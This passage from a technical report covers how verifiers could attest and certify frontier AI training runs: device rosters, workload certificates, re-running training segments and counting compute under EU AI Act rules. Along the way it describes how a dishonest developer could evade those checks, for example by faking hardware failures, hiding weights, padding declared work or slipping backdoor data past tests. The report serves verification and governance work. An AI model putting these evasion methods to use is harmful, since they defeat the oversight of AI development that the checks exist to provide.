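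If the verifier instead wanted a full hardware report from every GPU each minute, a 90-day run would produce about 130 TB. Spina and colleagues say operators should evaluate the burden of frequent GPU reports themselves. Checking a host's behaviour every minute is sensible, but hourly reports are probably enough for GPU firmware if their timing is random.

Under the draft, a machine also fails automatically if it sends nothing for twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at the default setting. Each result carries a number that must be higher than the last, so nobody can pass off an old result as a new one. Authorised parties can also request evidence outside the regular schedule, and a verifier could use these requests for its random checks.

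The framework appraises the raw evidence inside or next to the protected machine and sends out only signed results, which doesn't suit a verifier who distrusts the prover. Spina and colleagues recommend attesting the appraiser's settings. This helps, but the verifier should still ask for the original GPU reports.

### Revealing a restart between checks

Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware was present the whole time, not just when the verifier asked:

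- *A hardware counter.* The chip adds one to a permanent counter for every clock cycle that it runs without properly signed firmware. If the number has risen since the last check, the chip has run something else.
- *An uptime record.* The approved software keeps a log of the time since it started.
- *A password in memory.* The verifier sends the chip an encrypted password at startup, and the chip stores it only in memory. A restart erases the password, so the chip can't return it later.
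- *Power meters.* A separate sensor shows whether the machine ran continuously.

Suppose a GPU reports at noon on Monday that it has been running for 30 hours. At noon on Tuesday it should report 54 hours. If it reports 5 hours, it restarted at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, and the verifier should have a fresh attestation from that time. If the verifier has none, the operator must explain what happened between Monday's report and the restart.

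These records are proposals, and a verifier would have to confirm that a particular GPU supports them. An uptime record also would not reveal an attack that exploits a firmware flaw without restarting the chip. Baker and colleagues mention another option, firmware that removes the setting for disabling secure boot, but note that manufacturers have tried this and left exploitable flaws.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) explains that engineers keep updating data, algorithms and code during a run of several months, and sometimes have to roll back a change. Each new version of the training program has a different hash, so the verifier needs a dated list of approved versions to distinguish an ordinary update from a prohibited one.

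### How often hardware fails

Each failure forces the operator to restart or replace something, and failures are frequent at this scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades. The other 419, nearly eight a day, were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If unexpected interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 48 a day, or one every half hour.

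Salpekar and colleagues report newer data from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. But they also give a rate for 100,000 GPUs of one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. They don't explain why this is almost three times the rate scaled up from the smaller job, so a verifier should plan for the whole range.

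Over 90 days, that is 2,600 to 7,200 interruptions. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions in the newer job. If the operator has to remove a server after each hardware failure, it would remove 22 to 62 servers a day, and the original roster would be out of date within hours.

Operators keep spare servers ready for this. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a small run, which trained a language model on 60 servers with four more in reserve. When a server failed, the team swapped in a spare and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. ByteDance keeps some machines on warm standby, which made recovery up to 11 times faster in a test on 16,384 GPUs.

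The roster should include spare servers too. At K2's ratio, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 830 in reserve, with more than 6,600 GPUs. The prover could use these for an undeclared job if nobody checks them until they join the run.

### Replacing one server

Suppose a GPU in a 100,000-GPU cluster develops a memory fault at 10:00 on the thirtieth day. GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions in the newer Meta job, at 22.9%. With a roster and peer certificates in place, the replacement should go as follows:

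1. *Removal.* The job stops, and the operator's software takes the whole server out. The verifier revokes the certificates of its eight GPUs, eight network cards, four switches and confidential virtual machine. The roster now lists these 21 devices as removed, with the time and the reason.
2. *Replacement.* The software picks a standby server from the roster's list of spares and gives it the failed server's position in the job.
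3. *Fresh attestation.* The verifier sends a new nonce. The standby server returns evidence from all 21 of its devices, and the verifier checks the evidence and the connections inside the server. Under Spina and colleagues' framework, the new machine can't take over the old one's permissions, even if the two are identical.
4. *New keys.* The verifier issues certificates tied to the public keys in the new evidence. The other servers check these before they agree on link keys with the newcomer. If the removed server shared a key with a larger group, the whole group has to replace that key.
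5. *Updated roster.* The verifier and the prover sign a version with 21 devices removed and 21 added. Training then resumes from the latest checkpoint.

Attestation should add little to the restart delay. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, including about 200 seconds to set up the connections. Checking one server's evidence might take a few seconds, and the verifier can check standby servers in advance, so that they need only a fresh report when they join. But the checks have to be automatic. If an inspector needed half an hour to approve each replacement, another server could fail before the first had been replaced.

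Meta's newer system divides the GPUs into replicas, groups of thousands that each train on a different part of the data. When a GPU fails, its replica stops and the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues report that this reduces the delay from ten minutes to three and raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The set of GPUs doing the work therefore changes during the run, so an auditor needs to know when each replica left and returned. The verifier also can't use each failure to check the whole cluster, because most GPUs keep running.

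If the operator misses a step, an auditor would see a mismatch between records:

| Missed step | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Marking the old server as removed | Eight GPUs on the roster that no longer answer, and two servers listed for the same position |
| Revoking the old certificates | A removed server that could still join the run until its certificates expire |
| Attesting the new server | A server in the job with no evidence from after 10:00; its peers should have refused it |
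| Tying the new keys to the evidence | Connections that use a key missing from every report |
| Updating the roster | Valid reports and network connections from eight unlisted GPUs |
| Recording where the old server went | Eight GPUs that leave the roster and never reappear in repair or disposal records |

A mismatch isn't proof of cheating. If the operator's software makes a mistake in 1% of hardware replacements, there will be 20 to 56 mismatches in 90 days. The auditor should find out how long each mismatch lasted and whether the devices have evidence from before and after the mismatch. Accepting a new server without any attestation is more serious than updating the roster late, because the other servers can't have been enforcing the certificate check.

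A dishonest prover could also report failures that never happened, then use the supposedly broken servers elsewhere. Published failure rates vary too much for the verifier to detect this from the number of reported failures. Scaled to a 90-day run, they imply about 2,000 to 5,600 hardware failures, so a prover with 2,000 real failures could invent another 1,000, remove 8,000 working GPUs, and still report a total well within that range. The verifier therefore has to inspect a random sample of the removed servers and track the rest until the operator repairs or destroys them.

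## Tying the cluster to a particular training run

A prover could keep its roster accurate through 90 days of server replacements and still mislead the verifier about what the cluster did. The verifier needs a signed link between the chips and the file that holds the finished model to establish that the chips produced that model, as well as being configured correctly.

A workload certificate, the signed record of a computation's code, data and results, can supply this link in three steps:

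1. A server's attestation report includes the public key of the software in its confidential virtual machine.
2. That software runs the training and signs a certificate with the matching private key. The certificate includes a hash of the resulting model.
3. The verifier hashes the model that the developer presents and compares the two hashes.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) uses keys this way for its own certificates. Anyone can check a certificate after the program that signed it has shut down, which would suit an auditor who arrives months after a training run.

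### What the certificate contains

For a run on a large cluster, a certificate needs at least these fields:

| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code hash | Hash of the training program, its libraries and its settings | Did the approved program run? |
| Data commitment | A hash that fixes the training data without revealing it | Did the prover swap the dataset afterwards? |
| Starting checkpoint | Hash of the model's saved state at the start | What did this stretch of training build on? |
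| Ending checkpoint | Hash of the saved state at the end | What did it produce? |
| Device roster | Version number and hash of the signed roster | Which chips did the work? |
| Time interval | Start and end times | When did they do it? |

Each checkpoint hash should cover the optimiser state as well as the weights. The optimiser turns gradients into weight changes, and its state includes running averages of earlier gradients. If the hash covered only the weights, a prover could alter these averages between two stretches of training and so change what the model learns next.

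Chantasantitam and colleagues define a training certificate that contains hashes of the dataset, the model's architecture, the settings, the trained model and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces for the model). It doesn't include a roster or a starting checkpoint. A cluster that stops and restarts over months needs both, though a single machine that trains a new model in one go hardly needs them.

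### A chain of three segments

Take the 90-day run in which a GPU fails at 10:00 on day 30. The latest checkpoint dates from 09:40, and training resumes from it at 10:10 with a replacement server. If the prover also ends a segment at the close of day 15, the run has three certificates:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | A | B | C |
| Ending checkpoint | B | C | D |
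| Roster | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Time interval | Days 1 to 15 | Day 16 to day 30, 10:00 | Day 30, 10:10, to day 90 |

The verifier checks that A is the agreed random starting point and that each later segment starts from the previous segment's final checkpoint. It also checks that version 2 of the roster replaces exactly the failed server's 21 devices, and that every code hash is on the dated list of approved programs. The ten-minute gap on day 30 should match the restart in the operator's log, and D should match the finished model.

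If the prover had secretly trained checkpoint C on extra data elsewhere, segment 3 would start from a different hash and the chain would break. The 20 minutes of work after 09:40 did not affect the model, but certificate 2 should record them because the rule for counting operations may include discarded work. The chain can't reveal a second model that branched from B if the prover deleted that branch's certificates.

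Developers usually change a model again before release, for example by fine-tuning it or quantising it (storing its weights with less precision). Chantasantitam and colleagues define certificates for both. Each certificate includes hashes of the model before and after the change, so the chain can continue past D to the version that customers use.

### One certificate from thousands of servers

No single machine handles the whole of a large run, so each of the 12,500 servers could sign a statement about its own part, giving its position in the job, the code it ran, the data it read and its piece of the checkpoint. A hash tree combines these statements into one root hash for the segment's certificate. At 1 kB each, the statements for one segment take up 12.5 MB. A real run with 7,200 interruptions would have at least as many segments, and the statements for 7,200 segments take up about 90 GB.

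Hashing a large model is quick if the servers share the work. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed about 27 seconds to hash a 15 GB model. At that speed, a single server would take about an hour to hash 2 TB of weights, but 1,000 servers could do it in about four seconds.

The servers' results can also be combined into one data commitment. In the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the program joins each record to its position in the dataset, hashes the pair to a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. If four records hash to 3, 5, 7 and 11, one server might read the first two and get 15 while another reads the rest and gets 77. Multiplying 15 by 77 gives 1,155, the same result as a single server reading all four. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the servers read the records, so the certificate should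 record that order separately for anyone who wants to repeat the training.

The servers exchange gradients at every step, so one compromised server can affect the final model even if the other 12,499 statements are accurate. Chantasantitam and colleagues think their design can extend to distributed training, but they leave the problems of corrupted machines and verification complexity to future work.

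### Declaring the workload

The verifier also has to know which data in the cluster's memory is the model. It can't assume that the files leaving the cluster are the trained weights, because a prover could encode a forbidden model inside harmless-looking output. And because the cluster can generate data itself, the verifier can't assume that all the training data came from outside.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose a protocol based on declarations. Secure boot ensures that the AI chips and CPUs run system software that the verifier trusts. The protocol then works as follows:

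1. *Declaration.* When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model). It also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and any users' data. It declares the code simply by loading it.
2. *Check or log.* The system software compares the declaration with the code and the running job. In training, for instance, the real weights should take part in all-reduce operations and be the cluster's main output at the end. If the software doesn't do this check itself, it signs a log of what happened.
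3. *Test.* The verifier tests the log later, either with confidential computing or on a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and secures the trusted cluster, while the prover supervises its use and limits what information leaves it.
4. *Compliance.* Once the verifier knows which weights and data are real, it can test whether they follow the rules, for example with a safety evaluation.

Checking the job as it runs avoids storing so much sensitive data, but a log lets the verifier use tests that the prover couldn't study beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping programs in secure storage until better tests exist, which might deter a prover who could fool today's tests. This is a good reason to prefer logs for a run that lasts months and a model that stays in use for longer.

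### Approved code can still hide the real model

Step 2 is unsolved. Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems for on-chip verification, because nobody has a reliable way to identify the real code, weights and data when the prover disguises them.

As with AICert, the code hash shows which program ran but not what it does. For example, a training program might treat part of its dataset as instructions, so its behaviour would change with the data while its hash stayed the same. In a simpler trick that Baker and colleagues describe, "training" code copies finished weights out of the data instead of computing them, and every hash in the certificate could still be correct.

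A prover could disguise the weights by declaring a small, harmless model and keeping a larger one in memory labelled as temporary storage. It could disguise data by rewriting biological sequences to look like ordinary text.

One way to restrict the code is to require a fixed structure. Baker and colleagues suggest that every update should have the form

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i)),

where W(i) is the weights after step i, g(i) is the gradient for that step's data, and u is a simple rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The prover supplies separate functions for the model's prediction and error, the gradient and the update rule. The verifier connects these functions itself and isolates each from the others. It also computes the gradient with a method it already trusts. The update rule then has no access to the data, so it can't simply copy weights from it.

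The function that computes the model's prediction and error remains the best place to hide something, because it needs access to both the weights and the data. Isolating the functions may also slow the program down. Baker and colleagues say the prover may therefore have to submit two versions, one for inspection and one that runs at the claimed speed, and show that their outputs are similar enough.

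To check the training data, they suggest looking at word statistics, tracing random samples to public datasets, and having an AI model look for suspicious material. Each method has weaknesses. For example, somebody could plant a coded message in a public dataset, and a rule that allows only old datasets would make the model worse.

### What researchers have built

Laminator, a forerunner of the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, produced training certificates with Intel SGX, which isolates a program rather than a whole virtual machine. Asokan reports in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that it hashed the dataset, settings, architecture and trained model. This added at most 0.32% to training time. But Laminator ran small classifiers without a GPU, so that figure is weak evidence of the overhead for large language models.

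Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on one H100. Certification added 0.014% to the training time when the whole dataset fitted in protected memory. When the program read records from disk, certification added 5.61%, which was about 24 minutes on a job of almost seven hours. For fine-tuning models with up to eight billion parameters, it added at most 2.27%. The baseline already included confidential computing, so these figures cover only the time added by hashing and signing.

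CACTEE, by Akkus and Rimac of Nokia Bell Labs, records where a computation ran and how much energy it used, along with hashes of its code, inputs and outputs. A certificate can include the certificates of its inputs, so a model's certificate could include the certificate for its dataset. The system uses a controller program in Intel SGX and a confidential virtual machine with an H100. Its published examples are dataset checks, model benchmarks and software builds, the longest of which took about three hours. There are no timings for the same work without certification.

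CACTEE's assumptions don't suit a frontier run. Akkus and Rimac assume that the data or model owner doesn't collude with the certification service's operator, and that the code is public. A frontier developer may be both owner and operator, and its code is secret. CACTEE's energy figure is also an estimate made inside the virtual machine, so the verifier shouldn't treat it as a meter reading.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to certifying a distributed run. Its software adds a signed record to a chain at every update, with fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data. To fingerprint the weights with little computation, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. Changing only a few weights would alter this fingerprint. The software also replays randomly chosen updates to check that they follow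 the declared training procedure. If it replayed 1% of updates, a prover who falsified 460 of them would have about a 1% chance that none of the false ones were replayed.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including sharded training and training on several machines. Their reference run with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. However, their method doesn't rely on attested GPUs. The fast version depends on a deliberately obscured program and assumes that the trainer can't forge it or take it apart. That assumption may be good enough for academic leaderboards, the intended use, but a state or a large AI company could assign a whole team to breaking the program.

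| System | Largest training job reported | Added training time | Distributed training? | Attested GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Small classifiers | Up to 0.32% | No | No |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 124 million parameters from scratch; 8 billion fine-tuned | 0.014 to 5.61%; up to 2.27% for fine-tuning | No | One H100 |
| Akkus and Rimac | None | No baseline | No | One H100 |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% | Yes | No |

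None of these systems certifies a distributed run on attested GPUs. A useful next experiment would combine Liu and Sharma's update records with signing keys held in attested virtual machines, starting with two eight-GPU servers.

Older GPUs have no confidential mode, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use them anyway. A protected program on the CPU holds the model and optimiser state, sends the heavy gradient calculations to an untrusted GPU, and recomputes a random selection of the results. The approach is slower to scale because the CPU has to apply every update.

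### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can test a certificate by repeating some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls its version of this proof-of-training-data. The prover gives the verifier a transcript with the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the data listed between them, and compares the result with the second.

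The results won't match exactly, because GPUs introduce small random differences. The verifier therefore divides the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold based on honest repeats.

A transcript could pass this test and still be false, since a prover might search for a different dataset that leads to the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues hash each item in the dataset, then hash those hashes together with a short number the prover chooses. The result is the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in the dataset produces an unrelated order, so the prover can't arrange examples to steer the model towards weights it already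 has.

They also found a test that works on every segment. A language model predicts text better just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. The verifier subtracts the model's error on a training example from its average error on unseen text. If the transcript is honest, the difference should usually peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that example. Testing 1% of the data in each segment took only 1.3% of the original training compute.

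Certificates make these tests stronger because a prover who has already signed the checkpoint hashes can't invent new checkpoints after learning which segments the verifier will re-run. Re-running also shows what the code does, which the verifier can't learn from the code's hash.

### Which false histories the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

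- *Gluing.* The transcript switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint, which could hide everything the second model had learned before that point. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- *Interpolation.* The prover invented checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones. These could imitate a normal error curve, but they lacked the usual peak in memory for recent data.
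- *Adding data.* The prover secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment. The memory test missed both, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. An unusually large change in the weights pointed to the segment, and re-running it exposed the mismatch.
- *Leaving data out.* The prover skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data. The memory test distinguished even the smallest omission from honest training, although the verifier would have to re-run the segment to confirm it.

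Asokan calls earlier methods of this kind, known as proof-of-learning, error-prone and not robust. Choi and colleagues designed their defences against the attacks in the two papers he cites, so his criticism applies better to the older methods. But the newer tests still miss small additions to the training data, such as a few examples that plant a backdoor, and modest additions confined to a few segments. A prover might also combine several attacks, or secretly lower the learning rate to hide a suspicious jump in the weights.

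Choi and colleagues' experiments were also small, using four A40 GPUs and published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

Re-running training at frontier scale requires a large trusted cluster. For a run of nine million GPU-days, the memory tests would take 117,000 GPU-days at 1.3%, and re-running 1% of the training would take another 90,000. About 2,300 GPUs could do both in 90 days. With one segment per hour, 1% is about 22 segments. If the prover falsified a tenth of all segments, this sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it falsified 1%, the chance would be only about 20%, so the verifier should use the tests that need little compute to choose which segments to re-run. To save more compute, Choi and colleagues suggest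 having the prover repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that partial re-running was one to five years away. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated analysis of transcripts from sampled chips as needing research and development.

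### Reinforcement learning is harder to check

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, so the training data doesn't exist when the run begins. The prover therefore can't hash the data to fix the initial weights and the data order. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training. The protocol does work when data arrives in large batches, because the prover can derive a new seed from each batch. But in reinforcement learning the prover can influence what goes into a batch after seeing the current weights, and so might choose examples that secretly steer the model.

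The verifier can still re-run an update if the prover saved the attempts and their scores, but it must also confirm that the declared model produced those attempts. The certificate could commit to the tasks and the scoring program in advance, and record the checkpoint and random seed behind each attempt. The verifier would then regenerate a sample of attempts before repeating the weight update. Baker and colleagues think the randomness of inference hardware can be controlled with little overhead, which would make this practical for text. If the model searched the web or ran other software during an attempt, the prover would also have to save every response the model received, and the verifier would need a way to check that those responses were genuine.

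## Adding up the compute of the run

A chain of accurate certificates shows what the cluster did, but the verifier still has to work out how much computation that took. Total run compute is the number of operations that count towards one model's development under a stated rule. The rule greatly affects the total, because a frontier model's history includes failed experiments, generated data and earlier models. A developer who leaves some of these out can report a much smaller number.

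### What the total includes

The European Union already has such a rule. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. Developers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

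| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent's outputs | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's attempts | No |
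| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded samples can add a lot to the total. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate all 100 to find those 10.

The same logic should apply to reinforcement learning. The model's attempts at tasks are private generated data, so the operations that produced them count, even for attempts that the developer threw away. The exception for reward models covers training a reward model but not running it. A developer that scores billions of attempts should therefore state whether it counted the operations used for scoring.

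It is less clear whether to count the compute from abandoned branches. If engineers try a new setting from checkpoint B, dislike the result and return to B, the abandoned work probably falls under the exception for failed experiments. But that compute counts if they later merge the branch's weights into the final model or train the final model on the branch's outputs. A treaty might need a broader rule, because an abandoned branch is still a trained model that the prover could keep.

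Distillation can also make a total misleading. A developer might train a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then use its outputs to train a small one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the outputs are private, the compute used to generate them counts towards the small model's total, but the compute used to train the large model doesn't. The small model could therefore stay under the EU threshold even though much of its ability came from a model far above it.

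For models without systemic risk, the European Commission uses a narrower rule that counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's weights. Anyone who quotes a total should therefore say which counting rule they used.

These rules appear to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no revision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a slip, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026 but, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

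The Commission warns that its list of exceptions may change as technology evolves. A workload certificate should therefore record each kind of work separately, so that a verifier can recalculate the total under a new rule without asking the prover to reconstruct old records.

### Counting from the model and its data

The simplest estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of data. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore approximately

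C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model with a trillion parameters, trained on 52 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^12 × 52 × 10^12 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

D has to count repeated tokens each time the model trains on them. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. A data commitment fixes the 61 billion tokens but not the number of passes, so a developer who reported only the size of the dataset would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

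In a sparse model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should be the number of these active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model activates only 50 billion parameters per token, the same 52 trillion tokens take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the dense figure. A prover who falsely reported 25 billion active parameters would reduce the total to 7.8 × 10^24, which is under the EU threshold.

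The count needs another correction for long texts, because a language model also compares each token with the ones before it. In a standard design, one layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which take 24d² operations per token for a prediction. In a text of n tokens, the comparisons add about 2nd operations per token on average, an increase of n/(12d). For a width of 16,384, the increase is about 4% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% with texts of 131,072.

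The Commission mentions this correction in a footnote but compares the text length with the number of parameters, a test that practically every language model passes. It should compare the text length with the model's width.

Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed to predict it. Suppose the dense trillion-parameter model produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning, and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on that quarter takes 1.5 × 10^25. Counting only the training would miss more than half of this stage's compute.

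Attestation can support most of the inputs to the compute total. The certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings and the data. An attested training program could also count the tokens it processes and sign the count. But a hash of the settings doesn't reveal the number of parameters, so someone the verifier trusts has to read the settings. For a sparse model, that person also has to check how the program chooses the active parameters. The prover merely asserts that the list of workloads is complete and that the program does nothing besides the declared training.

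### Counting from the chips and their time

The second estimate starts with the hardware. The European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak number of operations per second for one chip, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the workload achieves.

For 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days, at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

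1. Ninety days last 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds.
2. The cluster's GPUs are available for 7.8 × 10^11 GPU-seconds in total.
3. At full utilisation, they could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations.
4. At 40%, they perform about 3.1 × 10^26.

The assumed peak is close to that of an H100, for which the Commission uses 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the number of GPUs changes during the run, the verifier can divide the run into periods using the dates in the signed roster, apply the formula to each period, and add the results. For a cluster with several kinds of GPU, the Commission uses an average peak, weighted by the number of each kind.

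Attestation supports the first three inputs fairly well. The roster and its evidence give the number of GPUs, the certificates give the start and end times, and each report identifies the GPU model, which determines the peak. If the roster lists every chip, the verifier can calculate the ceiling of 7.8 × 10^26 from these inputs without relying on the prover's claims.

Utilisation is the weak point, since no attestation report includes it. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. For one language model that took 370,000 hours on H100s, 50% utilisation gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while 40% gives 5.3 × 10^23.

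A developer often calculates utilisation by dividing the 6 × P × D estimate by the cluster's capacity. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula returns the same estimate. The two totals would match, but the second would not give the verifier an independent check.

### The same 40% can mean very different totals

The 3.1 × 10^26 figure also depends on what "peak" and "40%" mean.

*Number format.* The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the peak in the example is for 16-bit numbers. If the whole run used 8-bit numbers at 40% of the higher peak, the total would double to 6.2 × 10^26 operations and the ceiling to 1.6 × 10^27. A verifier who doesn't know the number format should therefore calculate the ceiling from the fastest format the chip supports.

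*Recomputed activations.* Activations are the intermediate results of a prediction. The program uses them again to calculate gradients, but they take up a lot of memory, so developers sometimes delete and recompute them. Recomputing all of them adds two operations per parameter and token, raising the total from six to eight. The Commission lets developers leave out the extra two. If the 40% includes them, only three quarters of the operations count, or 2.3 × 10^26.

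*Idle time.* If a developer measured the 40% utilization only while training was running, time lost to restarts and replacements would lower the total. Over 90 days, the total would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the GPUs spent 80% of the time on useful training, as in Meta's newer system, and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP if they spent 44%, as in the older one.

*Clock speed.* A chip's peak is proportional to its clock speed, and GPUs slow down when they get too hot or reach a power limit. If the clock averaged 20% below the speed used to calculate the peak figure, and the 40% was a share of the peak at that slower speed, the total would be 2.5 × 10^26. A clock 5% faster than assumed would raise the ceiling to 8.2 × 10^26.

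| What the 40% refers to | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, over all 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit peak | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| All operations, including recomputed activations that don't count | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Only the 80% of the time spent training | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Only the 44% of the time spent training | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| The peak at a clock 20% slower | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 4.5 times the lowest, although each comes from the same 100,000 GPUs, 90 days and truthful report of 40% utilisation. To avoid this, the parties should define utilisation as the number of operations that count under the rule, divided by the number the GPUs could perform over the whole period at their rated peak for a stated number format.

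Reinforcement learning needs its own utilisation figure because it includes generating text, which usually uses much less of a GPU's arithmetic capacity than training does. Applying one percentage to both would overstate the total, so the verifier should apply the formula to each stage separately.

### Counting operations on the chip

The most direct method would be for each GPU to count its own operations and sign the result. The verifier would then not need a utilisation estimate.

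Current attestation reports don't include such a count, because they cover only a GPU's identity, firmware and settings.

NVIDIA's GPUs do have performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. But a GPU fails attestation when it is in the developer mode that opens these counters, so a prover can't add the readings to a valid report. Even if the counters were open, software on the host would read them, so the verifier would have to trust that software as well.

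A signed counter would need new firmware or hardware. The closest proposal is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which discusses giving AI chips a separate processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done. An operation count would be a natural claim to include. The paper warns that existing commercial security designs are often not secure enough for agreements between states, so a counter added to today's firmware might satisfy a regulator but not a rival government.

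Such a counter would have to keep its value through restarts and never go down. A GPU running at 40% of 10^15 operations per second would overflow a 64-bit counter in less than 13 hours, so the counter would have to use larger units, such as billions of operations. The verifier would send a nonce at the start and end of each segment and subtract the first signed reading from the second. If one GPU's count rose by 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, its average utilisation was 40%.

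The counter should keep a separate count for each number format. It couldn't distinguish training from evaluation, or a first calculation from a repeated one, so the verifier would still need the workload certificates to decide which operations belong in the total.

| Method | What attestation could sign | What the prover merely asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Hashes of the program, settings and data; tokens counted by an attested program | That the program does only the declared work and no workload is missing; active parameters, unless someone inspects the settings |
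| Chips and time | Number and model of GPUs; start and end times | Utilisation; idle time; number format, unless someone inspects the settings |
| Operation counter | The count itself, on future chips | What the operations were for |

Until chips have signed counters, the best available total comes from the first method, with the ceiling from the second as a check. If a developer declares a dense model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the first method gives 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. On the example cluster, this implies 23% utilisation over the 90 days. The declaration could be honest, because failures and slow networks waste a lot of time, but the verifier should ask for logs that explain the gap between the total and the ceiling.

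### Padding a declaration to hide other work

A prover can also cheat by declaring more work than it did. If a rule caps total compute, the prover has a reason to understate its total. But if the verifier compares declared work with the capacity of the known chips, the prover may want to overstate its total to hide capacity used for a secret project.

A prover could hide other work on its GPUs by claiming to recompute activations that it actually stores. Suppose it declares that its program recomputes all activations and that the GPUs performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations in total. If it has enough memory to store the activations instead, it can skip a quarter of the declared operations. This frees 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a second model using almost eight times the compute set by the EU threshold.

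Re-running a segment wouldn't reveal the trick, because the verifier would get the same checkpoint whether or not the prover had recomputed the activations. Other forms of padding work the same way, such as calculating everything twice "for reliability" or declaring long evaluations that never took place.

Attesting the program's code makes this harder. If the approved program really recomputes activations and nothing else can run on the GPUs, no capacity is left for the prover's second project. The prover would then have to hide that project inside the approved program, for example by labelling it as an evaluation.

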